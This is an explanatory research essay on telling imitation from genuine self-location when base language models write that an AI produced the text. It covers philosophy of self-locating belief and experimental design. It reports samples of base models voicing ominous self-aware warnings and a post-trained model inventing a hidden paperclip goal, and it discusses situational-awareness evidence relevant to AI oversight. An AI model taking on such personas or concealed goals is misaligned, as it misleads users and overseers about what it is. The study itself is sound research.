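# Telling self-location from imitation when a base model says an AI wrote the text

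## What base models say about being AI

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers turn one into a chat assistant in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of books, web pages and computer code. The result is a base model. In the second, post-training, developers adjust the base model with example dialogues, human preferences and reinforcement learning until it behaves like a helpful assistant, which is the only kind of model most people have used.

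People who work with base models have noticed that the models occasionally write, partway through a story or an essay, that an AI or a language model produced the text. These AI-authorship statements are often true, since a language model may well have written most of the page. But a true statement doesn't show that the model worked out something about its situation. It may have copied the line from science fiction or from the many chatbot transcripts on the web, and the text would look the same either way.

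### From prediction to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The context is the text the model is continuing, whether a person supplied it or the model produced it. The model assigns a probability, p(next token | context), to every token that might come next. In pre-training, the penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the author wrote. A probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of about 0.5, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training then changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the penalty.

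Every position in every document is an exercise of this kind. *Simulators* (Janus, 2022), an influential essay on what sort of thing a base model is, derives four exercises from the sentence "The answer is a question": predict "answer" from "The", "is" from "The answer", and so on.

Producing text from a language model's predictions requires a loop called sampling, which Reynolds and McDonell (2021) describe in *Multiversal views on language models*. Each step draws one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the context, and feeds the longer context back into the model. Because the draw is random, the same opening can lead to different continuations on different runs. Reynolds and McDonell built a writing interface for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that keeps the alternatives as branches of a tree. Loom, a tool made by Janus, works in the same way, offering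 several continuations at each point and letting the user pick which one to continue from.

A base model given a question may answer it or continue with more questions, because questions in the training data often come one after another (Šekrst, 2026, *Who Put the I in AI?*). Post-training removes this habit with little text compared with pre-training. In Šekrst's example, the first step is further training on exemplary dialogues between a user and an assistant, which uses about 0.6 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in pre-training. Later steps push the model towards answers that human raters prefer.

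### A model without a fixed speaker

Many people wrote the web, so a model that predicts it well must be able to continue anyone's writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) illustrate this with a short story from the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. They argue that to complete the story sensibly, the model needs some representation of what Linda and David each believe and want, and of what the story's implied author intends, but it doesn't need views of its own about the job.

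*Simulators* calls the model a simulator, meaning a rule for how text develops, and calls the characters and narrators that develop under this rule simulacra. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, even though the laws of physics govern how the pen moves. Similarly, a belief expressed in sampled text belongs first to the character or narrator who is speaking.

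*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) develops the idea with a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, and then asks what the object was. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never chose one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think a model likewise carries a range of possible speakers, which each new token narrows. They conclude that a base model has no true voice of its own that a clever prompt could bring out.

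The "I" in a base model's output refers by default to whoever the text suggests is writing, so "I am a language model" can be a line of dialogue like any other. The training data contain many fictional AIs whose lines a model could imitate. Shanahan and colleagues mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the *Terminator* films and *Ex Machina*. Marks and colleagues give an example of how readily a model draws on stories about AI, though theirs comes from a post-trained assistant, Claude Opus 4. When they began its reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example in thought experiments about runaway AI. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded that goal.

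People who use the simulator picture admit that it is a way of talking. *The compleat cybornaut*, a 2023 introduction for people who work with base models, defends such frames only as aids to predicting what a model will do. These frames still leave room for inference, because a model has to estimate who wrote a page in order to continue it well. Janus reported that the base version of GPT-4 could infer a lot about a writer from a few careful paragraphs. It also made systematic mistakes, assuming that nearly everything Janus was involved in would appear on the web forum LessWrong and usually dating texts to 2020 or 2021. A model that can infer this much about a person from their prose could perhaps also recognise a language model's prose, and a narrator or character might then state that conclusion. The statement would still be role-play, but it would carry real information about the text.

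### What training rewards

Self-location means that a model represents itself as producing this text now, which goes beyond recognising that some language model wrote it. Pre-training gives a model very little reason to learn this. All the text exists before the model reads it, and the model's predictions have no effect on the next word. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) argues that the model is never exposed to the consequences of its outputs during pre-training, so nothing encourages it to model those consequences or recognise its own writing. The hypothesis "this very model is writing this page" is also false of the pages in the training data, so a model that gave it weight would gain no accuracy and might lose some.

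The weaker conclusion, that some language model wrote the text, can improve a base model's predictions. Web pages about earlier language models quote their output, and recognising a sample as machine-written helps predict the human comment that follows it.

When people sample from a base model, its own tokens join the context, which doesn't happen in training, and after a page or two they may make up most of it. According to *The compleat cybornaut*, models of the GPT-3 type make no explicit internal distinction between the user's prompt and the text they have generated since. But the generated text drifts away from the tone of the human opening and accumulates small oddities, which later predictions build on. The text therefore contains evidence about its origin, though whether base models use that evidence is an open question. One measurement by Asvin G. and Lindsey is evidence against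 this. The base version of OLMo-3, an openly released model, was no more confident when reading its own text than when reading text from other models, whereas its post-trained versions were more confident when reading their own.

### The reports

*Janus' GPT Wrangling*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about Janus's experiments, relays the most often retold case. GPT-3 is writing a story set in the Victorian era when it mistakenly has a character take out her cell phone. The phone is now part of the context, and the model continues the text as if a human author had written it. A human author might have included the phone because the scene is a dream or the characters live in a simulation. So the characters begin to remark on the inconsistencies in their world and to wonder aloud whether it is real.

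Astral Codex Ten calls each step predictable, and that seems right. The characters' suspicion is close to the truth, because a machine did make the error, but the post explains it by the habits of human novelists. That explanation doesn't require the model to represent a language model, let alone itself. The same post quotes a more spectacular sample, a continuation of a Harry Potter fan fiction in which a professor lectures on magical books that hold every possible version of their story, until the lecture slide starts to type itself. The post calls this a rigged demo, because Janus had spent a long time choosing among branches and the blogger then quoted the best parts.

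Another kind of statement in that post is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the model telling a story. GPT-3 sometimes repeats one sentence over and over, then breaks off and correctly remarks that the passage is an example of text from a language model. This is probably because its training data included discussions of its predecessor, GPT-2, which people often illustrated with samples of this same fault, so endless repetition became a sign that a comment on language models was coming. In one sample, which Janus got while trying to generate documentation for Loom, GPT-3 wrote "and" on line after line and then announced an essay on how to use GPT-2. Naming the wrong model suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because even a model that had correctly concluded that a machine wrote the page would have had no text about GPT-3 to take the right name from.

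Janus's notes on the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI opened to only a small number of researchers, report that text Janus steered through Loom tended to describe itself and Loom, although nobody had introduced either idea except through the hints given by choosing among branches. This usually happened quickly, sooner than with earlier base models, and sooner still when the text was coherent. The model was also less tolerant of flaws. After a slightly incoherent passage, it would fairly often rebuke the user for letting it generate such gibberish and then emit an end-of-document token. Janus also saw a related cluster of what the notes call "ominous warnings", which told the user that they were playing with cursed technology that understood itself, that they should never have built this interface because it would end the world, or that they would turn into an empty nightmare if they read on.

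Two features of these notes fit an inference better than the Victorian phone does. The rebukes followed real defects in the text, and a branching interface for language models is a fairly specific thing to describe. The second is weaker evidence because the model may have read about such an interface. Reynolds and McDonell had described one in print in early 2021, and the model's habit of dating texts to 2020 or 2021 suggests that its training data reach about that far. Janus's own first long session, in which Janus was trying to keep the text on a planned topic, produced only indirect allusions and nothing that read as an address from the model. By Janus's count, the notes rest on only two deep open-ended sessions.

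Participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, tried to produce the effect with an older OpenAI base model, code-davinci-002. Their notes, *Situational awareness example* (2023), describe characters who ask some version of "are we in a simulation?" once enough oddities have accumulated. The effect sometimes arose easily by accident, but it was not always easy to produce deliberately. In one trial, the prompt had two robots from Stanisław Lem's stories announce that they were simulated. In one continuation, the robots resolved to turn on the simulation. Another drifted into nonsense, which the participants attributed to memorised Lem. Without further prompting, the characters seldom pursued the discovery. The participants call these observations "weak hunches" and note that a training corpus with so many stories about simulated worlds might well lead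 conversations there.

Examples from a more recent base model, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, draw less on novels and more on chatbots. Users got it to speak as Sydney, the erratic persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in February 2023. Gwern's essay *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* finds this unsurprising, because journalists and users had spread Sydney's conversations across the web, Meta had collected huge amounts of web text, and no post-training had hidden the persona. Such a model can speak fluently as a troubled AI without access to any fact about itself.

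These reports are anecdotes. None of them includes the number of samples without an AI-authorship statement, so they can't show how often a base model makes one. Janus was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share the GPT-4 base outputs when writing the notes, so other people have only a description of the text and can't check it. The outputs also use horror-story conventions, such as cursed machines, forbidden interfaces and warnings to stop reading. A system that had established what it was would have no particular reason to use these conventions, but no particular reason to avoid them either, since a base model expresses whatever it has inferred in the voice that the text calls for.

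More transcripts of the same kind would therefore settle little. When a text becomes strange, a model that merely imitates stories about self-aware machines will write that an AI is behind it. A model that has detected real traces of machine writing will do the same, because those traces are part of what makes the text strange. Distinguishing the two requires an observation that would be likely if the model had inferred its situation and unlikely if it were copying.

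## Four readings of the statement and what each predicts

"Copying" and "inferring" are still too vague to give such an observation. A model can copy from novels or from chatbot transcripts, and the two kinds of copying appear in different places. It can also infer either that some language model wrote the page or that it is itself writing the page.

### One sentence, four explanations

Suppose a base model has been continuing a ghost story for two pages. The narrator opens a drawer and finds a loose sheet with the words "this page was written by a language model."

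Trope imitation means that the model writes the sentence because the text resembles fiction in which machines or characters discover what they are. Here the narrator can't leave the house, distrusts her memory and keeps finding notes in her own handwriting. Stories that start like this often end with the discovery that the house isn't real, and a language model is a newer explanation for that than a dream or a mad scientist. This reading predicts that the model would be just as likely to write the sentence if a person had typed the same two pages.

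Under the chatbot convention reading, the model writes the sentence because the text resembles assistant transcripts, where phrases such as "As an AI language model" are common. A ghost story resembles them less, but its first page might open with a request for a scary story and its second might end with an offer to change the ending. Such transcripts often include a note that an AI wrote the story. This reading predicts that the model would add the same note if a person had typed the request and the offer.

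Authorship inference means that the model concludes from features of the text that some language model wrote it, without concluding anything about itself. For example, the narrator's brother might die on the first page and pour tea on the second, though the prose stays fluent. If machine text contains such slips more often than published fiction does, they are evidence of a machine author. The model would reach the same conclusion if a different model had written the pages, and it would still be correct.

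Self-location means that the model represents itself as the system producing this text now, and predicts accordingly. On this reading, the "language model" on the loose sheet is the one computing the next word. The definition includes prediction because a representation that changed no prediction could not show up in the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that a system that is acting might keep its predictions narrow, since every random draw adds noise to a text it then has to continue.

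We can't tell from the grammar which explanation is right, because even the third-person sentence on the loose sheet could have come from a system that had located itself.

### Knowing that a model wrote it, and knowing that I did

Philosophers have studied the gap between authorship inference and self-location in human cases. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every trip round the counter, and Perry finally realised that the torn sack was in his own cart.

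Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped and straightened the sack because he came to believe "I am making a mess". Perry argues that no description can replace the "I". Suppose he had instead come to believe that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi was making a mess. That would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am that philosopher", which brings the "I" back in. Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs". For example, two lost campers who trust the same guidebook can agree on every sentence in it and still disagree about where they are.

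A language model can be in the shopper's position. Its own oddities build up in the context, like the sugar on the floor, and it may conclude that a language model wrote the text. Even if it concluded that the writer was a base model trained by OpenAI on text up to 2021, it would learn nothing about itself until it added "and I am that model".

*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) makes the difference precise. Philosophers usually treat the content of a belief as a proposition, which for Lewis is the set of possible worlds where the belief is true. Lewis proposes using properties instead, which he treats as sets of possible individuals. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does, a property that either everyone in a world has or no one does. Other properties, such as standing in aisle five of a certain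 library, belong to only some inhabitants of a world, and no proposition corresponds to these. Lewis calls self-ascribing a property belief *de se*, "about oneself". Believing that a language model wrote the ghost story only narrows down which world one lives in, while believing "I am writing it" also picks out an individual within that world.

Lewis takes the library from another of Perry's examples. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads a biography of Lingens and a detailed account of the library, and still doesn't know who or where he is. Lewis adds two gods who know every proposition true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is.

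A base model has learned from text and very little else. Its training data may describe models much like it in detail without indicating that it is one of them. Lewis's solution for Lingens is to combine reading with perception. If the books imply that exactly one person is in the situation Lingens sees around him, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five, he can work out who and where he is.

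The nearest thing a language model has to looking around is comparing each token with its own prediction. The surprise of a token x is −log p(x), the same quantity as the penalty in training. If the sampler drew the token from the model's own predictions, the average surprise is

Σ p(x) · (−log p(x)) = H,

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the prediction was. A writer who chooses tokens with different probabilities q(x) produces an average surprise of Σ q(x) · (−log p(x)), which has no particular reason to equal H. Close agreement between surprise and entropy over a long page would therefore be some evidence that this model is the writer. The equality holds only if the sampler uses the predicted probabilities as they stand. If it favours the likelier tokens, as many samplers do, surprise falls below entropy.

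Even with this evidence, a model can't fully locate itself. A second copy of the same network would write text that matches equally well, so neither copy could tell which one it is, like the gods. And a model that reads a page it wrote last week makes the same predictions it made while writing it, because those predictions depend only on the weights and the tokens in the context. So a model could only guess at the "now" in "this system is producing this text now". In practice, tests for self-location compare a model's own text with text from other sources.

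The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) treats Lewis's and Perry's accounts as the two most prominent, though philosophers still disagree about whether such beliefs form a special kind. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that they do, at least in the sense he intended in 1979. To judge a base model, we need only the modest part of the argument, which is that a system can hold one of the two beliefs without the other, and that they would lead it to behave differently.

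### How a true inference could arise

None of this explains why a text predictor would attribute the text to a machine. One possible explanation starts from the fact that checking an answer is often easier than producing it.

Suppose a textbook sentence begins "The prime factors of 8,633 are". The human author factored the number before writing the sentence, so the correct answer, 89 and 97, comes next. A model that can't factor the number in time spreads its probability over primes of about the right size, and the sampler might draw 83 and then 107. Once both numbers are in the context, checking them is much easier than factoring 8,633. Their last digits, 3 and 7, multiply to 21, so their product ends in 1 and can't be 8,633.

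The order of writing causes a similar problem on a larger scale. Scientists usually write an abstract after doing the research, although it comes first on the page. A base model has to write the abstract before there are any results, then produce a paper that fits it. In an essay, it may state a thesis and then have no good evidence to offer three paragraphs later.

People mostly make different mistakes from language models. Someone who can't factor 8,633 seldom states a false answer with the calm confidence of a textbook. A model's training data may include quoted samples from earlier language models that mix fluency and error in this way, and the model can match the errors in its context to those samples. The GPT-3 loops that Astral Codex Ten described would be a crude case of this.

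The reasoning has the form of Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds of a hypothesis:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a machine wrote the text, divided by its probability if a person did. Suppose 1 in 10,000 pages resembling this one is quoted machine output, and each error is 20 times as probable in machine text. After one error, the odds of a machine author are about 1 to 500. After three they are nearly even, and after four they are 16 to 1. These figures are illustrative, and they treat the errors as independent, even though a careless human writer may make several. But they suggest why an AI-authorship statement might appear after a page or two rather than at the start.

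This route supports only authorship inference, since any competent reader could follow it. A model can also have the evidence and still misstate who wrote the text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six open base models on German texts by people and by AI. Simple classifiers could read a text's origin from the models' internal activations, yet the models' own answers were often near chance, and some models ranked the texts the wrong way round. Classifiers that saw only word frequencies did at least as well as those reading the activations, so separating the texts required no self-knowledge. The clues also depended on the kind of text. In several models, a classifier trained on newspaper articles got the origin of chat messages backwards. A model that recognises machine-written essays may therefore do badly with ghost stories.

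### When a statement about oneself counts as evidence

Šekrst proposes a general standard for a model's statements about itself, aimed mainly at claims about consciousness and drawing on Perry, Lewis and the philosophy of testimony. Its reference condition requires the "I" in a report to refer to the system that produced the report. Its causation condition requires the state described to have helped produce the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining has the same content as a live remark, but a listener can't learn today's weather from it. One can test for causation by asking whether the report would have been different if the state had changed but the prompt had not.

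A report can be true and still fail this test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that, without inspecting itself, correctly says it is a transformer-based language model because it was trained to say so.

Šekrst turns the two conditions into three requirements for admitting a report as evidence. Frame invariance requires the report's content to stay stable when the same question is asked in a different setting, including one that presupposes the opposite answer. Self-specificity requires the "I" to refer to the system in all of those settings. A report can meet the third requirement, provenance, in two ways. The first is that its wording was merely available in the training text, and no training stage selected texts so as to make that wording the default. The second is that researchers can change the report by altering an internal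 state while the prompt stays fixed, provided they can identify the state by something other than its tendency to produce such reports. Šekrst finds that base models' reports fail frame invariance and self-specificity and meet provenance only in the first way. Meeting it that way removes one reason to dismiss a report but gives no reason to believe it.

Causation is the most useful of these ideas for AI-authorship statements. It is also easier to test here than for consciousness, because an experimenter can choose who writes a text, but nobody knows how to switch a model's consciousness on and off. Šekrst keeps the prompt fixed and varies the model's state, which is impossible here because identical texts produce identical predictions whoever wrote them. The experimenter instead has to compare texts that match in genre, subject and quality but differ in origin.

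Only self-location fully requires reference and self-specificity. A model can conclude that a machine wrote the page without referring to itself. But "this page" must still mean the text in the context, not the loose sheet in the narrator's drawer.

Frame invariance is too strict in its original form. Šekrst reasons that a speaker with access to a state will reject a false assumption about it, as a person in pain would if told that they felt none. Inferring authorship involves no such access. A byline naming a human novelist is evidence about who wrote a page, and a good reasoner should give it some weight. A base model also has to continue a story as a story, so it may state its conclusion less often when narrating as a Victorian governess than when writing an essay. But within each frame, it should still say that an AI wrote the text more often for machine text than for human text.

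For provenance, passing in the first way tells us little, because base models do it almost automatically. The second way is demanding but suits the question well, because researchers know which texts machines wrote. They can look for an internal representation of a text's origin without using the model's statements, then alter that representation and see whether the statements change.

### If everything is imitation

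*Role-Play with Large Language Models* argues that everything a dialogue agent says is role-play. An objector can use this to dismiss the distinction between inference and imitation. On this view, a base model remarks that a language model wrote the page because similar remarks followed similar pages in the training data. Calling one such continuation an inference and another a copy makes the model sound more capable without adding any fact.

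A base model that detects machine writing does so through patterns it learned from text, and it states the result in words it learned the same way. This doesn't rule out real detection. A bank clerk who can spot forged signatures also learned from examples, so it is more useful to ask what the patterns respond to than whether the model learned them.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) describes two tasks that illustrate this. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its reply included the claim that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. They attribute this to mimicry of human writers. They also asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. The model has no direct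 access to the setting and can't have learned its current value in training, but the setting affects the text, so the model can infer the answer from the text. They count a correct answer reached this way as a minimal case of introspection. Both answers came from a model trained on text, but only the temperature estimate depended on the fact it reported.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "introspection" for a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. Someone who learns whether they have a fever by reading a thermometer hasn't introspected, because a bystander could have read it too. Authorship inference isn't introspection by that standard either, but it can still be informative about a text.

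Their experiments raise a more serious problem, which is that the theme of a text can determine what a model says about itself. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then judge their own sampling temperature. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models', and no better than chance. The theme of a ghost story could likewise determine what a model says about who wrote it.

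The reply to the objector is therefore a measurement that holds the genre fixed:

likelihood ratio = P(statement | machine text, genre) / P(statement | human text, genre).

If a model makes the statement in 4 of 1,000 continuations of machine-written ghost stories and in 1 of 1,000 continuations of human ones, the ratio is 4, and seeing the statement multiplies the odds of machine authorship by 4. If the rate is 4 in 1,000 for both, the statement is no evidence of who wrote the text, even when it is true. The objector can still fairly describe a ratio of 4 as imitation of people who are good at spotting machine text, but that is no longer a reason to ignore the statement.

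The human texts used for comparison have to match the machine text in strangeness as well as genre. Machine text may contain more contradictions than human text, and contradictions may lead the model to produce a trope no matter who wrote them. The human ghost stories should therefore include some with contradictions, such as a dead brother who pours tea.

A ratio above 1 doesn't settle whether the model is locating itself. Evidence of self-location would require the model to respond differently to its own text than to another model's, and the results so far are discouraging. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), some post-trained models can identify their own text, but base models can't. Even the post-trained models' success is hard to interpret, and that paper treats it as recognition of the Assistant character. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self"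 of a Large Language Model?*, found that 13 of 25 open chat models represent messages in their own role differently from identical messages in other roles. But this difference follows the role label in the chat format regardless of who wrote the message, and a base model continuing plain text has no such label.

Self-knowledge can be confused with recall in other models too, not only in base models. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. They concluded that the two positive studies didn't separate self-knowledge from memorisation.

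### How the readings mix

The four readings can all contribute to one statement. A simple way to picture this is to let h stand for a kind of page the model might be continuing, such as a novel, a chatbot transcript, a sample of machine output or its own output. Then

P(statement | context) = Σ P(h | context) · P(statement | h, context),

with the sum running over the kinds of page. The network may not compute anything so tidy, but the formula shows how the readings combine. Errors in the text can raise the probability that the page is machine output. The machine samples that people liked to share online include some in which the program suspects that it lives inside a computer, so the continuation may come out melodramatic. Such a statement is an inference in its timing and a trope in its wording.

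A sentence therefore rarely has only one correct reading, and the tests measure how much each reading contributes across many samples. The table gives the predictions for a model in which only one reading contributes.

| Test | Trope imitation | Chatbot convention | Authorship inference | Self-location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling many continuations from neutral openings | Statements cluster in fiction and in eerie or dreamlike text | Statements cluster in questions and answers, with stock phrases | Statements become more frequent as machine text and its errors build up, in any genre | Statements become more frequent as the model's own text builds up |
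| Changing the frame | Common in stories, rare in plain reports | Common in assistant-style dialogue, rare elsewhere | Rates vary, but machine text draws more statements than human text in every frame | The model's own text draws more statements in every frame, and "I" keeps referring to the system |
| Changing who wrote the text, with subject, genre and strangeness fixed | No difference | No difference once the formatting matches | More statements after machine text, whichever model wrote it | More statements after the model's own text than after another model's |
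| Removing text about AI from the training data | Statements disappear along with the stories | Statements disappear along with the transcripts, even if the stories stay | The model loses the words and perhaps the idea of a language model, but may still treat machine text as odd | The model loses the words, but may still treat its own text differently |
| Measuring and altering internal activations | Altering a representation of fiction changes the statements; altering one of the text's origin doesn't | Altering a representation of assistant dialogue changes the statements | Altering a representation of human or machine origin changes the statements | Altering a representation of own or foreign text changes the statements |

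## Collecting statements without causing them

In sampling, the first test in the table, an experimenter gives a base model ordinary openings, lets it write, and counts how often the text says that an AI wrote it. The experimenter can cause such statements without noticing. The model's training data may include thousands of chatbot replies, the prompt may hint at machines, or someone may keep only the most striking continuations.

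### Choosing the model

A model described as a "base model" may now have been trained on example dialogues. Many developers end pre-training with a stage called midtraining, in which the model still learns by predicting text, but from a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model family that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured, lists the full midtraining mixture of about 100 billion tokens. It includes 1.1 billion tokens of example dialogues from a post-training dataset, 5 billion from Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions, and roughly 8 billion of reasoning traces, in which language models solve problems step by step. The developers separated the messages in each dialogue with blank lines instead of the special markers that chat models use, so a model trained on these dialogues could start writing an assistant transcript without any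 visible sign of it.

Chatbot text also enters training data in less direct ways. The filter that rated web pages for Olmo 3 was trained partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text, so it probably favours pages that read like a chatbot's answers. The developers of K2-V2, another open model, added an instruction-tuned model's questions and answers to web documents during pre-training, according to *K2-V2* (2025). Developers who add no chatbot text themselves may still end up with some. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a base model trained only on web pages and e-books, some of which turned out to contain many answers from OpenAI's models.

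A base model's behaviour is a poor guide to what it was trained on. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48 percent of them on average. Two of the models were released after ChatGPT and often refused like a chat assistant. The third, LLaMA 1, was trained only on web pages collected before ChatGPT's release. It also refused about half the requests, but in short, blunt sentences. The wording of the refusals was therefore a better guide to the training data than the refusal rate was, though LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model, which may explain some of the difference.

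A model whose developers have published its training data is a safer choice. A tool described in *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of the OLMo 2 models' training data for passages that match an output. A word-for-word match makes copying the likelier explanation, but the model may have paraphrased something even if the search finds no match.

Researchers can also use published data to check what kind of instruction text a model has read. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan in the pool for OLMo 2's midtraining. Šekrst tested checkpoints of the smallest OLMo 2 model from before and during midtraining, and the model's predicted continuations of "As an AI language model, I don't have" hardly changed. The test covers only one phrase, but it suggests that instruction data matter less when they don't contain an assistant describing itself.

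Older models avoid much of the problem. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as relatively clean because of its age, but OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data. Pythia, a family of small open models, was trained on a public corpus that predates the spread of assistant transcripts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model with an even earlier cutoff. The training text for these last two models contains no chatbot output to imitate, but it also doesn't mention language models, so they can't make the statement in its usual form.

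An experimenter can reasonably run both an older model and a recent one, each with a published corpus, using the checkpoint from before midtraining where developers have released it. If only the recent model produces statements that an AI wrote the text, the cause could be the chatbot transcripts in its training data or its greater ability to draw inferences. If the older model produces them too, chatbot transcripts can't be the whole explanation.

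### Choosing the openings and settings

The openings shouldn't mention AI, machines, simulations or authorship, or use the layout of a chat, such as a request followed by a space for the reply. Even a short introduction can greatly change a model's responses. According to a comment beneath *Base LLMs refuse too*, Pythia refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", but refused all of them when the prompt first explained that a curious user was talking to a polite artificial intelligence assistant.

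A title can have a similar effect. *language ex machina* is an essay that code-davinci-002 wrote from little more than the heading "Natural Language as Executable Code". An essay with that heading may well turn to machine-written text, whatever the model has inferred. The first sentences of recipes, local news reports, letters and travel writing are better openings, provided they come from sources obscure enough that the model can't recite them. The set should also include some ghost stories, because if the model is imitating a trope, the statements should cluster there. The experimenter should label each opening's genre before sampling.

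A test for authorship inference needs continuations of a page or two, perhaps 1,500 tokens, and a record of where each statement appears. Šekrst stopped each continuation after 60 tokens, which is enough to answer a question but too short for this test.

Temperature also affects the count. A sampler at temperature T raises each probability p to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1, it uses the model's predictions unchanged. At T = 0.8, the setting in Šekrst's study, a token that was 50 times less likely than the most likely token becomes 133 times less likely, so low temperatures tend to hide rare continuations. Kissane and colleagues always took the most likely token, which makes a result easy to repeat but gives only one continuation per prompt, so it can't give a rate for that prompt. For AI-authorship statements, the natural main setting is T = 1 with no cut-off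 for unlikely tokens.

The experimenter should write all this down beforehand, along with the number of samples, because someone who keeps sampling until a good transcript appears will eventually get one. Šekrst piloted forty test items, then froze them and didn't increase the number of samples after seeing the results.

Researchers have to keep every continuation, including the empty ones produced when a model ends the document immediately, and they should keep each one whole. Šekrst's archive cuts continuations off at 300 characters, which barely affects short answers but would lose most of a ghost story.

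### What happens when a person picks the branches

Many of the best-known examples come from people using Loom, and choosing among branches changes the odds a great deal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 percent of a model's paragraph-long continuations allude to the text being generated. The chance of at least one allusion among k independent continuations is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^k.

If the model writes 20 paragraphs in a row and nobody chooses between alternatives, the text contains at least one allusion 33 percent of the time. A person who reads four branches at each of the 20 steps sees 80 continuations, and at least one of them contains an allusion 80 percent of the time.

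That person may well choose the branch with the allusion, since it is often the most interesting one on the screen. If having the allusion in the context raises the rate of further allusions from 2 to 20 percent per branch, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one of the next four branches will contain another. After a few such steps the text is openly about its own generation, even though the user wrote nothing about the subject.

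A person's small choices can also add up, even when no single branch looks unusual. Suppose a text reaches the statement only if the story takes the right turn at ten steps in a row, with a one-in-four chance each time. A model writing alone gets there about once in a million runs. A person who wants those turns and chooses from four branches at each step gets there about once in 45. Preferences can also steer a text away from the statement, as may have happened when Janus tried to keep a long session on a planned topic.

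A curated text can still show that a model can produce a passage, and it may suggest an idea for a proper test, but it doesn't show how often the model would produce such a passage. To measure that rate while keeping the branching interface, the experimenter can pick each branch at random, which amounts to ordinary sampling.

### How many samples are enough

If the true rate of continuations containing an AI-authorship statement is p, the chance that n independent continuations contain none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n. So if 1,000 continuations contain no such statement, the rate is below about 3 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence.

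A count of zero doesn't mean the model never makes the statement. A model that makes it once in 1,000 continuations on average has a 37 percent chance of not making it in a sample of 1,000. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behaviour's probability is much lower than 1/n, where n is the number of continuations sampled, the count is almost always zero and can't be used to distinguish one tiny probability from another.

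Comparing two rates takes more samples. In the earlier ghost-story example, the rates were 4 and 1 in 1,000. By the usual approximation, an experimenter would need a little over 4,000 continuations of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level.

These figures assume independent samples. Twenty successive paragraphs of one story count as one sample, because an allusion in the third makes another in the fourth more likely. A thousand continuations of a single opening provide a lot of information about that opening but very little about others, so it is better to use many openings with a few continuations each.

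The average can also hide large differences between openings. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of many prompts was to produce a harmful answer. Much of the risk often came from the few most effective prompts. If one of 500 openings led to an AI-authorship statement 40 percent of the time and the others never did, the average would be only 8 in 10,000. An experimenter who found this pattern should look for a hint in that one opening.

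Jones and colleagues also used the highest probabilities in a small set of prompts to predict the highest in a larger one. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The same method might show whether a larger set of neutral openings is likely to contain one that elicits the statement.

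### Reading the probability of a sentence directly

Instead of waiting for a statement to appear, an experimenter can take a fixed sentence s and read off how probable the model finds it at a given point:

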